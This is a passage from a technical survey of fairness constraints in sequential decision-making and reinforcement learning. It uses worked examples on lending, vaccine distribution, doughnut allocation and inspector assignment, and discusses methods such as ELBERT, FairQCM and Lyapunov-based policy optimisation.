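$$\Pr(\text{approve at step } h \mid A) = \Pr(\text{approve at step } h \mid B).$$

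Requiring equal approval rates is a linear constraint on the occupancy measure if each group and step has its own measure. The lending problem is still hard to solve because the bank cannot see who is qualified, so it must treat qualified and unqualified people with the same features alike. That condition is not linear. Equal opportunity adds another difficulty because its rates are ratios of occupancies.

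Their algorithm estimates from past data how people's scores and qualifications change. It starts with a loose limit on the approval gap and tightens it as data accumulate. They prove that the violation shrinks roughly in proportion to $k^{-1/3}$ after $k$ episodes, so halving it takes about eight times as many episodes. In a simulation with five score levels and eight steps per episode, their method achieved smaller gaps than a fairness penalty did at the same reward. However, a bank that plans ahead still pursues its own reward. Deng and colleagues attribute groups' long-run harm to a mismatch between that reward and people's well-being, which parity at each step does not remove.

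Parity at every step also does not guarantee parity overall. In the lending simulator, a bank that equalised approval rates among applicants who would repay at each step did not equalise them over the whole simulation. Srinivasan calls this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. The bank described earlier, which approved everyone in January and rejected everyone in February, is another example.

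Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, give an especially stark example:

| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 0 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 101 |
| Approved in group B | 0 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 101 |
| Gap in approval rates | 0 | 0 | 99/101 |

Several earlier methods add up the gaps, or their squares, over the steps, and both sums give a bias of 0 in this example. The bias is 99/101, or about 98 percentage points, when computed from the totals.

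Adding up the gaps also makes an applicant's chances depend on when they apply. Suppose the bank gives group B's only loan to one of the hundred first-step applicants instead of the lone second-step applicant. The bank still approves 1 of the group's 101 applicants, but the gaps are now −0.01 and 1, so their sum rises from 0 to 0.99. A bank that wants a small sum would therefore favour the lone applicant, whose approval changes a step's rate a hundred times as much as a first-step applicant's. Xu and colleagues call this "temporal discrimination".

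Equal approval rates at every step can produce unequal overall rates only if the shared rate changes over time and the groups apply at different times. This is because a group's overall rate is the average of its rates at each step, weighted by how many of its members applied then. In the example, the shared rate jumps from 0 to 1 just as the applicants switch from nearly all B to nearly all A. A bank that kept both groups' rates between, say, 30% and 35% at every step would also satisfy parity on totals, but it would have to approve about the same share of applicants in a recession as in a boom.

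A rule on totals has the opposite weakness. If 100 people from each group apply every year, the bank could approve only group A this year and only group B next year, and the totals would match, but this would not help the people from group B rejected this year. Rateike (2024) objects in *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* that long-term methods usually sacrifice short-term fairness and neglect the needs of the people affected now.

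A bank can try to limit both the short-term and long-term gaps. Hu and Zhang's method does this, and by the fifth round it had reduced each gap to 0.2 percentage points. But its accuracy in predicting repayment had fallen to 69%, compared with 92% for the model with no fairness rule.

### Why a gap between two rates is not a CMDP cost

Xu and colleagues call their measure Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, or ELBERT. At each step, a group has a supply $S_g(s,a)$ and a demand $D_g(s,a)$. For demographic parity, these are the group's approvals and its applicants. For equal opportunity, they are its qualified approvals and its qualified applicants. Let $S_g(\pi)$ and $D_g(\pi)$ be the expected discounted totals under policy $\pi$. A group's long-term benefit rate is $S_g(\pi)/D_g(\pi)$, and the policy's bias is the difference between the highest and lowest rates:

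$$b(\pi) = \max_g \frac{S_g(\pi)}{D_g(\pi)} - \min_g \frac{S_g(\pi)}{D_g(\pi)} .$$

The policy must satisfy $b(\pi) \le \delta$. The formula uses expected totals, so this is an expectation constraint, and the coin-tossing bank from the first section has a bias of zero.

In a CMDP, each decision adds a fixed amount to the total cost, regardless of what happens in the rest of the run. But the effect of an approval on a group's approval rate depends on how many of its members apply during the run. One more approval raises the rate by one percentage point if 100 apply and by a tenth of a point if 1,000 do. In the first section, demographic parity could be written as a cost of +2 or −2 per approval because half of all applicants were assumed to come from each group. In repeated lending, the policy can change the denominators, especially for equal opportunity, because loans affect how many people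 are qualified later.

The same problem arises when the bank mixes policies. In a CMDP, if two policies are within budget, so is a coin toss between them, because the mixture's expected cost is the average of their expected costs. Suppose one policy always leads to the January described earlier (90 applicants from group A and 10 from B, all approved) and another always leads to the February (10 from A and 90 from B, all rejected). Each policy has zero bias. But if the bank tosses a coin to choose between them, the expected totals are 45 approvals among 50 applicants in A and 5 among 50 in B, so the bias is 80 points. No set of ordinary CMDP costs and budgets can therefore allow both policies but exclude the mixture.

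### Putting every group's rate in the same band

Ordinary CMDP methods can still be used. The derivation below is not from Xu and colleagues or any other paper discussed here, but it uses only the definition of the bias.

The gap is at most $\delta$ exactly when there is some number $r$ for which every group's rate lies between $r$ and $r+\delta$. If the gap is at most $\delta$, the lowest rate can serve as $r$. Conversely, any two rates within a band of width $\delta$ differ by at most $\delta$. As long as every group has some expected demand, both sides can be multiplied by $D_g(\pi)$, which gives two conditions for each group:

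$$r\,D_g(\pi) - S_g(\pi) \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_g(\pi) - (r+\delta)\,D_g(\pi) \le 0 .$$

For a fixed $r$, both left-hand sides are expected totals of ordinary per-step costs, each with a budget of zero. In terms of the occupancy measure $x$, the conditions are linear:

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\big[r\,D_g(s,a) - S_g(s,a)\big] \le 0, \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\big[S_g(s,a) - (r+\delta)\,D_g(s,a)\big] \le 0 .$$

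Under demographic parity with $r = 0.30$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each rejection in a group adds 0.30 to the group's cost for the lower limit, and each approval subtracts 0.70. For the upper limit, each approval adds 0.65 and each rejection subtracts 0.35. These amounts do not depend on how many people apply.

To find $r$, the bank can solve one CMDP for each value on a grid from 0 to $1-\delta$ and keep the solution with the highest reward. With $\delta = 0.05$ and steps of 0.01, the bank solves 96 problems. Every solution has a gap of at most five percentage points, and the best one earns at least as much as any policy with a gap of at most four. A finer grid raises the four-point limit toward five.

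In the example with the two mixed policies, approving everyone fits the band from 95% to 100%, and rejecting everyone fits the band from 0% to 5%. The mixture has rates of 90% and 10%, so it fits no band of that width. A regulator could also rule out rejecting everyone by allowing only values of $r$ above, say, 0.30. This lower limit is a guaranteed minimum like those in the previous section, except that it applies to an approval rate.

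If the bank cannot see who is qualified, equal opportunity can bring back the non-linear condition that Deng and colleagues encountered. The lending simulator avoids this because repayment depends only on the score. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying can count as 0.7 of a qualified applicant, so the state does not need to include a hidden qualification. But the state includes how scores are distributed in each group, which usually makes the problem too large for a linear program. The bank would then have to train a policy for each value of $r$, perhaps with a Lagrangian method, and 96 training runs may take too much computation. A coarser grid would need fewer runs but could miss better policies.

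### Training on the gap directly

Xu and colleagues avoid the search over $r$ by using a penalty. Their algorithm, ELBERT Policy Optimization, maximises expected reward minus $w\,b(\pi)^2$, where $w$ is a fixed weight. They first state the problem with a limit $\delta$, but their training does not enforce a limit.

The algorithm improves a policy by following the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy increases the objective fastest. Standard methods can estimate the gradient of an expected total but not of a ratio. The quotient rule from calculus closes that gap:

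$$\nabla \frac{S_g}{D_g} = \frac{\nabla S_g}{D_g} - \frac{S_g\,\nabla D_g}{D_g^2} .$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side is an expected total or the gradient of one. Suppose a group has an expected 60 approvals among 200 qualified applicants. Approving one more of them raises the group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. Adding one more qualified applicant whom the bank rejects lowers the rate by about $60/200^2$, or 0.15 percentage points.

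In practice the algorithm works with advantages, as CPO does. It estimates one advantage $A$ for reward, one for each group's supply and one for each group's demand, and combines them into

$$A^{\text{fair}} = A - w \sum_g \frac{\partial b^2}{\partial z_g}\left[\frac{A^S_g}{D_g} - \frac{S_g\,A^D_g}{D_g^2}\right], \qquad z_g = \frac{S_g}{D_g} .$$

With two groups, the derivative is $2(z_1 - z_2)$ for group 1 and the negative of that for group 2. The algorithm therefore gives less credit to actions that raise the higher rate and more to actions that raise the lower one. It uses the result in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. With more than two groups, the algorithm replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations, so that all the groups affect training, not only the two at the extremes.

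Xu and colleagues tested ELBERT on a version of the lending simulator, measuring bias by equal opportunity on totals. ELBERT's bias was 0.02, compared with 0.16 for PPO trained only for reward, and it still earned a high reward. Two other fairness methods ended with more than four times ELBERT's bias. One added a penalty for past bias to each step's reward, and the other adjusted the advantages to discourage bias at the next step (see the section on inspections). In simulated vaccination, ELBERT had a bias of 0.01 and matched the reward of unconstrained PPO. In simulated inspections, it had the lowest bias and the highest reward. Xu and colleagues had made the vaccination and inspection tasks harder than the standard versions, partly because even unconstrained PPO had a bias of only about 0.05 in the original inspection task.

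The lending result is encouraging because approval rates among qualified applicants rose in both groups, so the improvement did not come from treating the better-off group worse. In this simulation, a larger weight on fairness even increased the bank's reward. But the simulation records whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which a real bank would not know.

The method also has the usual drawbacks of a penalty. Xu and colleagues used weights ranging from 10 in one task to 200,000 in another, and in some cases too large a weight made the bias rise again. The pressure from a squared penalty also fades as the gap closes, so training will usually leave some gap if closing it lowers the reward at all.

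A rate can also improve because its denominator shrinks, for instance if people stop applying after repeated unjust denials, as they do in the simulation in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues. In Xu and colleagues' lending test, the number of qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group fell only slightly, while the number of those applicants the bank approved rose a lot. Xu and colleagues suggest adding a reward for keeping up the number of qualified applicants in settings where it might fall further.

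## Fair vaccine distribution and the need to remember past decisions

Parity on totals does not measure when people receive things. Suppose an agency has 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries, A and B, and 20,000 doses become available each month. It could send all the doses to A for two months and then all the doses to B for two months, or it could send 10,000 to each country every month. Each country receives 40,000 doses under either plan. Alamdari, Creager and colleagues (2023) use vaccine distribution in *Remembering to Be Fair* to argue that fairness depends on the history of decisions and on when somebody checks it.

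| Doses received by the end of | A-first plan: A | A-first plan: B | Monthly plan: A | Monthly plan: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Month 2 | 40,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Month 3 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Month 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Both plans end with equal totals, but under the A-first plan country B gets no doses for two months. Later doses do not help people who fell ill in the meantime.

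### When to check

Suppose the norm is that both countries have received the same number of doses so far. Long-term fairness requires this only at the end of the process, so both plans pass. Periodic fairness requires it at regular intervals. If the agency checks every two months, the A-first plan fails at the first check. Anytime fairness requires it after every step. Bounded fairness requires it after set events, such as each million doses delivered, instead of on set dates, which makes more sense when supply is irregular.

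If A's plane lands on Monday and B's on Thursday, strict anytime fairness would rule out the monthly plan too. Alamdari and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. They also give a loose version of periodic fairness, in which the totals have to match only at some moment in every window of $k$ steps, whether or not anybody is waiting for a delivery then.

All four notions of fairness use totals since the start, which can hide recent unfairness. After ten years of equal deliveries, leaving B out for two months barely changes the ratio. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) warns that fairness over a long history does not guarantee fairness over shorter periods within it.

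Alamdari and colleagues combine these choices in what they call a fairness scheme. A status function $U$ turns the history so far into one number per party, such as doses received. A filter $B$ picks the times that count. An aggregation function $W$ combines the numbers from those times into a single score:

$$\text{score}(\tau) = W\big(U(\tau_{t_1}),\, U(\tau_{t_2}),\, \dots,\, U(\tau_{t_k})\big),$$

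where $\tau_t$ is the trajectory up to time $t$ and $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are the times that pass the filter.

Whether a plan counts as fair depends on the choice of $W$. One option is to average each country's status over time before comparing countries. Under the A-first plan, A's cumulative doses average 35,000 over the four month-ends and B's average 15,000, so the plan looks unfair even though the final totals match. If B went first in an identical second campaign, the two averages would be equal over the eight months. But comparing the countries at each month-end would still show one of them behind in six of the eight comparisons.

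Another option is to multiply all the numbers together, which is known as Nash welfare. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) do this in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* for a group of friends who eat out together, counting each friend as a separate person each time fairness is checked. They note that a high score may be impossible when fairness is checked at every step. For example, when doughnuts are shared out one at a time among three children, the first doughnut leaves two children with none, so the product is zero whatever happens afterwards.

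The status function can also track something other than a count. Alamdari and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the time each party has been in first place. If two children take turns getting a doughnut and Ann always goes first, the gap never exceeds one doughnut, but Ann is ahead or level after every doughnut and Ben is level only after every second one. Reversing the order in alternate rounds (Ann, Ben, Ben, Ann) puts each child in first place, alone or jointly, three quarters of the time.

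Identical items, such as doughnuts or doses, are easy to divide fairly, because giving each one to whoever has the fewest keeps everyone's totals within one of each other. It is harder when people value the items differently. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2024) requires that after every round, nobody would prefer another person's bundle once a single item is removed from it. Chen (2026) reports in *Temporal Fair Division* that with three or more people, this is sometimes impossible even if the planner knows every future item. Chen gives an algorithm with a weaker guarantee, that after each item arrives, every person would have at least an equal share, by their own valuation, if they were given one more item from somebody else's bundle. This algorithm also requires the whole sequence of items beforehand, which a vaccine agency seldom knows.

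### Why the present state is not enough

At the start of month 3, the agency has 20,000 doses in its warehouse under either plan. If the state includes only the warehouse stock, it is the same whether B is 40,000 doses behind A or level with it, so the program must treat the two situations alike.

Alamdari and colleagues prove the general point with a doughnut shop that has one state and two actions, giving the next doughnut to X or to Y. The gap between X's total and Y's total can be any whole number. A function of the current state, the action and the next state can take only finitely many values here, so no such function can equal the gap.

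A program without memory could toss a fair coin to decide who gets each doughnut. The expected totals are then equal, but the average gap between the actual totals is about 8 after 100 doughnuts and keeps growing. A program that remembers who got the last doughnut can alternate, so the gap never exceeds 1.

A policy needs memory when the norm applies to each run, but not when only expected totals matter. For any policy that uses the past, there is a memoryless policy with the same expected totals, though it may have to be random and depend on the time step. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the best action in a given state depends on what each party has already received, and they add those amounts to the state. But they score a policy by its expected totals, and a suitable memoryless policy could score just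 as well.

### Turning history into part of the state

State augmentation adds memory, such as counters, to the state so that a condition on history becomes a condition on the current state. Suppose three children share doughnuts that arrive one at a time, and no child may ever be more than one doughnut ahead of another.

1. Add three counters to the state, starting at (0, 0, 0).
2. After each decision, add 1 to the counter of the child who got the doughnut.
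3. Replace the rule about history with a state constraint: the highest counter minus the lowest must be at most 1.
4. Before each decision, allow only actions that lead to a permitted state.

If the first doughnut goes to child 1, the counters are (1, 0, 0). Giving child 1 another would make them (2, 0, 0), which the constraint forbids, so the next doughnut must go to child 2 or child 3. If child 2 gets it, the counters are (1, 1, 0) and only child 3 may have the next one. But if child 3 is out of the room, the program must discard the doughnut or break the rule. A strict anytime norm can therefore cause waste, and a tolerance of two would reduce it.

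The bank's remaining rejection budget, from the first section, is another such counter. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) proves that Bellman's equation holds once the remaining budget is part of the state, so standard learning methods apply.

Unlike a spent budget, a gap between two children's doughnut counts can be reversed, so a long-term norm should forbid only gaps that the remaining doughnuts cannot close. With ten doughnuts left, the largest acceptable gap is 10. The state must therefore include the number of doughnuts left as well as the gap. Similarly, for a periodic norm, the state must include the time left until the next check.

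### How much memory a norm needs

With $n$ people and at most $T$ doughnuts handed out, the counters have $\binom{T+n}{n}$ possible readings. The program can save memory by storing only how far each person is ahead of whoever has the fewest. If it also enforces a maximum gap of 1, very few readings remain:

| What the program stores | 3 people, up to 12 doughnuts | 5 people, up to 100 doughnuts |
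|---|---|---|
| Full counts | 455 | about 97 million |
| Differences from the lowest count | 235 | about 21 million |
| Differences, with the gap held to 1 | 7 | 31 |

The total number of states is each of these figures times the number of physical states. If the state also records which of the five people are present, full counts give about 3 billion states.

The numbers 7 and 31 do not depend on how many doughnuts arrive. The anytime norm is stricter than the long-term norm but needs less memory. To check the anytime norm, the program only has to know whether the gap has ever exceeded 1, which takes those 7 readings and one more that means "already broken". Under the long-term norm, a gap of 1,000 can still shrink to 1 later, so the program has to track gaps of any size, which takes unlimited memory over an unlimited run.

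Alamdari and colleagues show that finite memory is enough to track a status function if and only if the function has finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can recognise the histories that produce it. The section on temporal logic also uses automata, as memory for rules. Strict turn-taking meets the condition, since the program only has to store whose turn it is, but an exact, unlimited count does not.

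Considering only recent decisions limits the memory needed, but the limit may still be large. To keep each child's total for the last 12 doughnuts, the program must store the order in which the children received them, so that it can subtract the oldest doughnut from the right child's total when a new one is handed out. With three children, there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible orders, compared with 455 possible combinations of totals when the program counts every doughnut since the start of a 12-doughnut run.

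### Forgetting gradually

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting old allocations fade. If $u_t$ is what a person receives at step $t$, the program stores

$$Z_t = \gamma_p Z_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma_p < 1 .$$

If nobody can receive more than 1 per step, $Z_t$ never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma_p)$. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$, the limit is 100, and an allocation loses half its weight after 69 steps.

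They tested this in a simulation with ten people and two items per step, in which two of the people always got a high benefit from an item. Every program trained for a million steps. Programs that kept full counts worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps their allocations were as unequal as those of a program with no memory. Programs with fading memory still kept inequality low at 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure to the growing state space and conclude that discounting is necessary in practice. The experiment does not quite establish that, because they did not try storing differences, which stay small as long as the allocation stays fair.

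They also defend forgetting on moral grounds, citing evidence that people give less weight to distant events. In one of their examples, Alice is alone for ten steps and Bob then joins. A program with perfect memory gives Bob everything until he has caught up, which seems unfair to Alice.

Forgetting works badly for the vaccine example, however. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$ per month, the remembered totals at the end of the A-first plan are about 30,800 doses for A and 38,000 for B, because B's doses are more recent. A program designed to equalise these figures would send the next shipment to A, even though the actual totals are equal and B had to wait. Kumar and Yeoh say that perfect memory is especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where past disparities matter.

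### Learning from counters that might have been

Large memories slow learning because the program must learn what to do for each set of counter values. Alamdari and colleagues designed the FairQCM algorithm to speed up learning. It builds on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step.

FairQCM can learn from counter readings that never occurred, because the counters do not affect the physical world. Suppose the counters read (4, 2, 3), and the program gives a doughnut to child 2, who is present. They now read (4, 3, 3). Had they read (5, 4, 4) beforehand, the same action would have led to (5, 5, 4), and the program can calculate the reward for that without handing out another doughnut. It learns from these counterfactual experiences as well as the real one. In the three-person experiment, it considered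 the eight alternative readings in which each counter was independently one or two higher than in reality, so each real step provided up to nine experiences.

When the estimates fit in a table, FairQCM converges to the optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The program must choose the alternative readings before it sees the outcome of its action. If it generated extra experiences only after winning a lottery, for example, it would overestimate the chance of winning.

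The method could mislead a program if the past affects people in ways that the physical state leaves out. In the previous section's lending example, applicants may give up after repeated refusals. A bank that changes its count of past refusals but leaves the applicants' behaviour unchanged would then learn from events that could not happen.

Alamdari and colleagues compared FairQCM with programs that stored full counts, differences, or counts that reset to zero whenever everyone was level. They also tried a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the past. They ran each method ten times on each task:

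| | Small doughnut shop | Larger doughnut shop | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 5, each present 80% of the time | 4, in two groups, each applying 90% of the time |
| Steps per episode | 12 | 100 | 40 |
| Training | 100,000 steps | 1,000 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
| Fairness score | Nash welfare | Nash welfare | Minus the gap in number of loans |
| Best method | FairQCM | FairQCM | FairQCM |

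In the doughnut shops, the reward at each step was the logarithm of Nash welfare, with 1 added to each person's count so that a single zero would not make the whole product zero. Sharing 100 doughnuts equally among five people gives a reward of 15.2 at the last step, while giving them all to one person gives 4.6. A doughnut offered to somebody who was absent went to waste and earned nothing.

Fairness was harder to achieve in the lending task because one group started with a 50% chance of repaying and the other with 90%, so loans to the weaker group at first only broke even on average. All the methods still reached the required profit margin of 10%. The recurrent network was fairer than some of the programs with hand-made counters, which makes it a reasonable choice when nobody knows what the program should remember. However, its memory is 256 numbers without a fixed meaning, so an auditor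 can't read it directly as they could a counter.

FairQCM learns more from each real decision, but it doesn't reduce computation. In the larger doughnut shop, it trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the programs with ordinary counters and 256 for the recurrent network. The extra computation is worthwhile when real decisions have serious consequences, as with vaccines, but less so when a simulator can quickly generate more experience. All three tasks were tiny, and none involved vaccines.

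In these experiments, fairness was the reward rather than a constraint, and the bank received a penalty of 400 if it missed its profit target. A high score therefore does not guarantee that the gap stays within a given limit. To guarantee a limit, a designer can use the same counters in a state constraint, as with the three children, or give them to a shield that changes decisions before they break the limit, as Cano and colleagues do.

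## Allocating inspections fairly with Lyapunov methods

With counters, a program can track how far each group has fallen behind, but it still has to learn how to respond, and it may break the constraint many times while learning. Lyapunov methods try to prevent this by starting from a policy that already meets the constraint and allowing only changes that keep the policy within its limit. Researchers have also used the idea to divide inspectors fairly among sites, although this version doesn't guarantee that the constraint will be met.

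The name comes from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state, like the energy of a pendulum. If friction keeps lowering the energy, we can conclude, without calculating the pendulum's path, that it will eventually come to rest.

### A condition in each state that limits the total

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to CMDPs. Suppose an agency sends an inspector around several factories in a campaign that lasts 20 days on average. Each factory that is overdue for a visit adds 1 to the cost every day, and the agency's budget is an average total cost of 10. Its existing rota, the baseline policy $\pi_B$, has an average total cost of 6. The agency wants a policy that catches more safety problems without exceeding the budget.

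1. For each state $x$, calculate the expected remaining cost $D_B(x)$ and the expected number of days left $T_B(x)$ under the rota. At the start these are 6 and 20.
2. Spread the unspent budget evenly over the campaign. This gives a slack of $\epsilon = (10-6)/20 = 0.2$ per day.
3. Define the Lyapunov function $L(x) = D_B(x) + \epsilon\,T_B(x)$. At the start it equals $6 + 0.2 \times 20 = 10$, the whole budget.
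4. In every state, allow only policies for which today's cost $d(x)$ plus the expected value of $L$ tomorrow is at most $L$ today:

$$d(x) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,L(x') \;\le\; L(x) .$$

$L$ starts at 10 and reaches 0 when the campaign ends. Each day it must fall, on average, by at least that day's cost, so the costs total at most 10 on average, and the program never has to check the total. An action that would prolong the campaign also makes the daily condition harder to meet, because $L$ includes 0.2 for every remaining day.

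The condition is linear in the action probabilities. If $Q_L(x,a)$ is today's cost plus the slack plus the expected value of $L$ after action $a$, the condition becomes

$$\sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid x) - \pi_B(a \mid x)\big]\,Q_L(x,a) \;\le\; \epsilon .$$

Suppose the rota sends the inspector to factory 1 today, which gives $Q_L = 5.0$, while factory 2 would give 5.5. The new policy may choose factory 2 with probability up to 0.4, because this raises the expected $Q_L$ by $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, the largest increase allowed.

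The program picks the best policy that satisfies the condition in every state, makes it the new baseline and repeats. If the new policy has an average cost of 8 and still takes 20 days, the next slack is 0.1. Chow and colleagues prove that each new policy stays within budget and earns at least as much as the one before.

The slack can also differ between states. Chow and colleagues consider maximizing its sum over all states, which puts all of it in the state that the baseline reaches least often. If that state comes up once in ten campaigns, it gets a slack of $4/0.1 = 40$ and every other state gets none. An agency that did this could neglect factories almost freely in one rare situation but would have very little freedom elsewhere.

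### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the agency knows the transition probabilities, that every run ends within some maximum time, and that the first policy is within budget. If any policy can meet the budget, one that minimises the cost and ignores the reward can serve as the first policy.

The method may still fail to find the best permitted policy. The condition applies to each state separately, so a lower cost in one state cannot offset a higher cost in another during the same update. Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted set contains an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy and the slack is chosen suitably, but this is hard to check without already knowing the optimal policy. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so a single campaign may still cost 15.

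When there are too many states to list, neural networks have to estimate $L$ from experience, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. Chow and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle crossing a 25-by-25 grid, with a limit on the average number of obstacles it could run over. They started from a random policy, which might not have met the limit. Once their method found a policy that did, its later policies also met it. Lagrangian training was more likely to break the limit.

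Results on a robot task were less encouraging. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) extend the method to continuous actions such as steering, but promise only "near-constraint satisfaction". In a simulated navigation task, every method they tried, including their own, finished above the collision energy limit of 100. They attribute this to approximation errors, randomness and a limit that was perhaps too strict.

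The 2019 paper also shows that averaging the condition over the states the policy visits, instead of enforcing it in each state, gives essentially CPO's constraint.

### Dividing inspectors among sites

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, apply Lyapunov ideas to fairness. Their main test uses an "attention allocation" simulator from the same collection as the lending simulator. At each step, a program divides a fixed number of units of attention, like inspectors, among several sites. The number of incidents at each site is random, and its average depends on the site's current incident rate. Each inspector can discover at most one incident, so three inspectors at a site with five incidents discover three and miss two.

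A site's incident rate rises by 0.1 if it has no inspectors and falls by $0.1a$ if it has $a$ inspectors. The program earns 1 for each incident discovered and loses 0.25 for each one missed.

The fairness measure is the largest gap in discovery rates between any two sites, calculated from running totals:

$$\Delta(s_t) = \max_{k,k'} \left| \frac{\text{discovered}_k}{\text{occurred}_k + 1} - \frac{\text{discovered}_{k'}}{\text{occurred}_{k'} + 1} \right| .$$

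If the inspectors have discovered 80 of 99 incidents at one site and 30 of 99 at another, the gap is 0.5. The simulator records undiscovered incidents, but a real agency usually would not know about them.

### Penalising a gap that widens

Yu and colleagues train with PPO and change the advantage it assigns to each action. With a tolerated gap $\omega$ and weights $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the new advantage is

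$$\hat A_\beta = \beta_0 \hat A + \beta_1 \min\big(0,\; \omega - \Delta(s_t)\big) + \beta_2 \begin{cases} \min\big(0,\; \Delta(s_t) - \Delta(s_{t+1})\big) & \text{if } \Delta(s_t) > \omega, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The $\beta_1$ part is the threshold term, which penalises a gap above $\omega$. The $\beta_2$ part is the decrease-in-violation term, which penalises an action if the gap is already too large and then widens. Suppose the tolerated gap is 0.05 and the current gap is 0.20:

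| Gap after the action | Threshold term | Decrease-in-violation term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| 0.20 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 0.17 | −0.15 | 0 |

The threshold term is the same in every row because the gap of 0.20 existed before the program acted. Policy gradient methods learn by comparing actions, so lowering the score of every action in a situation by the same amount doesn't change the average update. PPO's limits on large updates may give the term some effect in practice, but most of the pressure towards fairness should come from the other term.

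The decrease-in-violation term is also weaker than its name suggests. It never rewards shrinking the gap, so a gap that falls from 0.20 is treated the same as one that stays there. Its effect shrinks over a long run because each new incident changes the discovery rate less. At a site where the program has discovered half of 20 incidents, missing one more lowers the rate by about 2 percentage points. At a site where it has discovered half of 1,000, missing one more lowers the rate by about 0.05 points.

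Yu and colleagues call this term a "soft requirement" based on the Lyapunov condition. A large enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas Chow and colleagues forbid any policy that breaks their condition. There is also no proof that the program can always stop the gap from widening. The method therefore has none of the guarantees of Lyapunov theory. Kushwaha and Biron (2025) similarly write in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that when methods add Lyapunov terms to the reward, safety becomes "soft" and the results depend on the weights.

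Yu and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid "reward engineering", but someone still has to choose the weights. For inspections, they weighted the ordinary advantage at 0.05 and the two fairness terms at 0.32 and 0.63. For lending, the weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Training does not enforce the tolerated gap $\omega$ as a limit.

### Results for inspections, loans and vaccines

Yu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary PPO, PPO with a fairness penalty in the reward, CPO and some hand-written rules. Six inspectors covered five sites in the easier inspection task and ten in the harder one.

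| Task | Yu and colleagues' method | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, 5 sites | About as much reward as PPO with a fairness penalty, and a consistently small gap | Low reward |
| Inspections, 10 sites | More reward and a smaller gap than PPO with a fairness penalty | High reward, and an equally small gap |
| Lending | More profit than a rule that enforced equal opportunity, but a larger gap | One of the smallest gaps, but no profit |
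| Vaccination | About as much reward as PPO with a fairness penalty, and an equally small gap | One of the smallest gaps, but the lowest reward |

CPO earned little reward with five sites partly because the simulator rewards discovering incidents. CPO pushed the incident rates to zero early in the run, which a real safety agency would want, but it then had nothing left to discover and earned almost nothing. With ten sites, CPO earned more than Yu and colleagues' method at first and was just as fair, but it took two to three times as long to train.

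The hand-written inspection rule sent each inspector to the site where another incident seemed most likely, and tended to concentrate them on one site at a time. It did reasonably well with five sites, but with ten the incident rates grew out of control. This is probably because, when all six inspectors visit one site, its rate falls by 0.6 while the rate at every other site rises by 0.1. The sum of the rates therefore falls by 0.2 with five sites but rises by 0.3 with ten. The rule nevertheless had a smaller gap than ordinary PPO or PPO with a fairness penalty, so a small gap does not show that the sites are well protected.

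In the lending task, the equal opportunity rule had the smallest gap, but it used the exact distribution of credit scores and the repayment probability at each score, which the learning programs lacked. Yu and colleagues' method earned more without this information. Profit roughly tracked the number of loans, so CPO may have kept its gap small partly by lending little.

The vaccination task used a small social network divided into two communities, with one dose available at each of 20 steps. The fairness measure was the gap between the communities in doses given per new infection. Ordinary PPO let this gap grow steadily, while Yu and colleagues' method and the fairness penalty quickly brought it close to zero. However, a policy can narrow the gap with doses that help nobody, because a dose given to someone who is no longer susceptible counts as much as any other.

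These results show that adjusting the advantage can work at least as well as a fairness penalty in small simulations. They are weaker evidence against CPO, because it did well in the harder inspection task. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is fair only by the chosen measure and may be unfair by another.

### Less favourable tests

The easier inspection task was a weak test because, as the section on lending mentioned, Xu and colleagues found that ordinary PPO had a gap of only about 0.05 there. They built a harder version with 30 inspectors and five sites, in which incident rates rise much faster than they fall. Undoing one step of neglect takes 20 to 50 units of attention, depending on the site. They also changed the reward so that it only penalised missed incidents, which removes the incentive to keep incidents coming.

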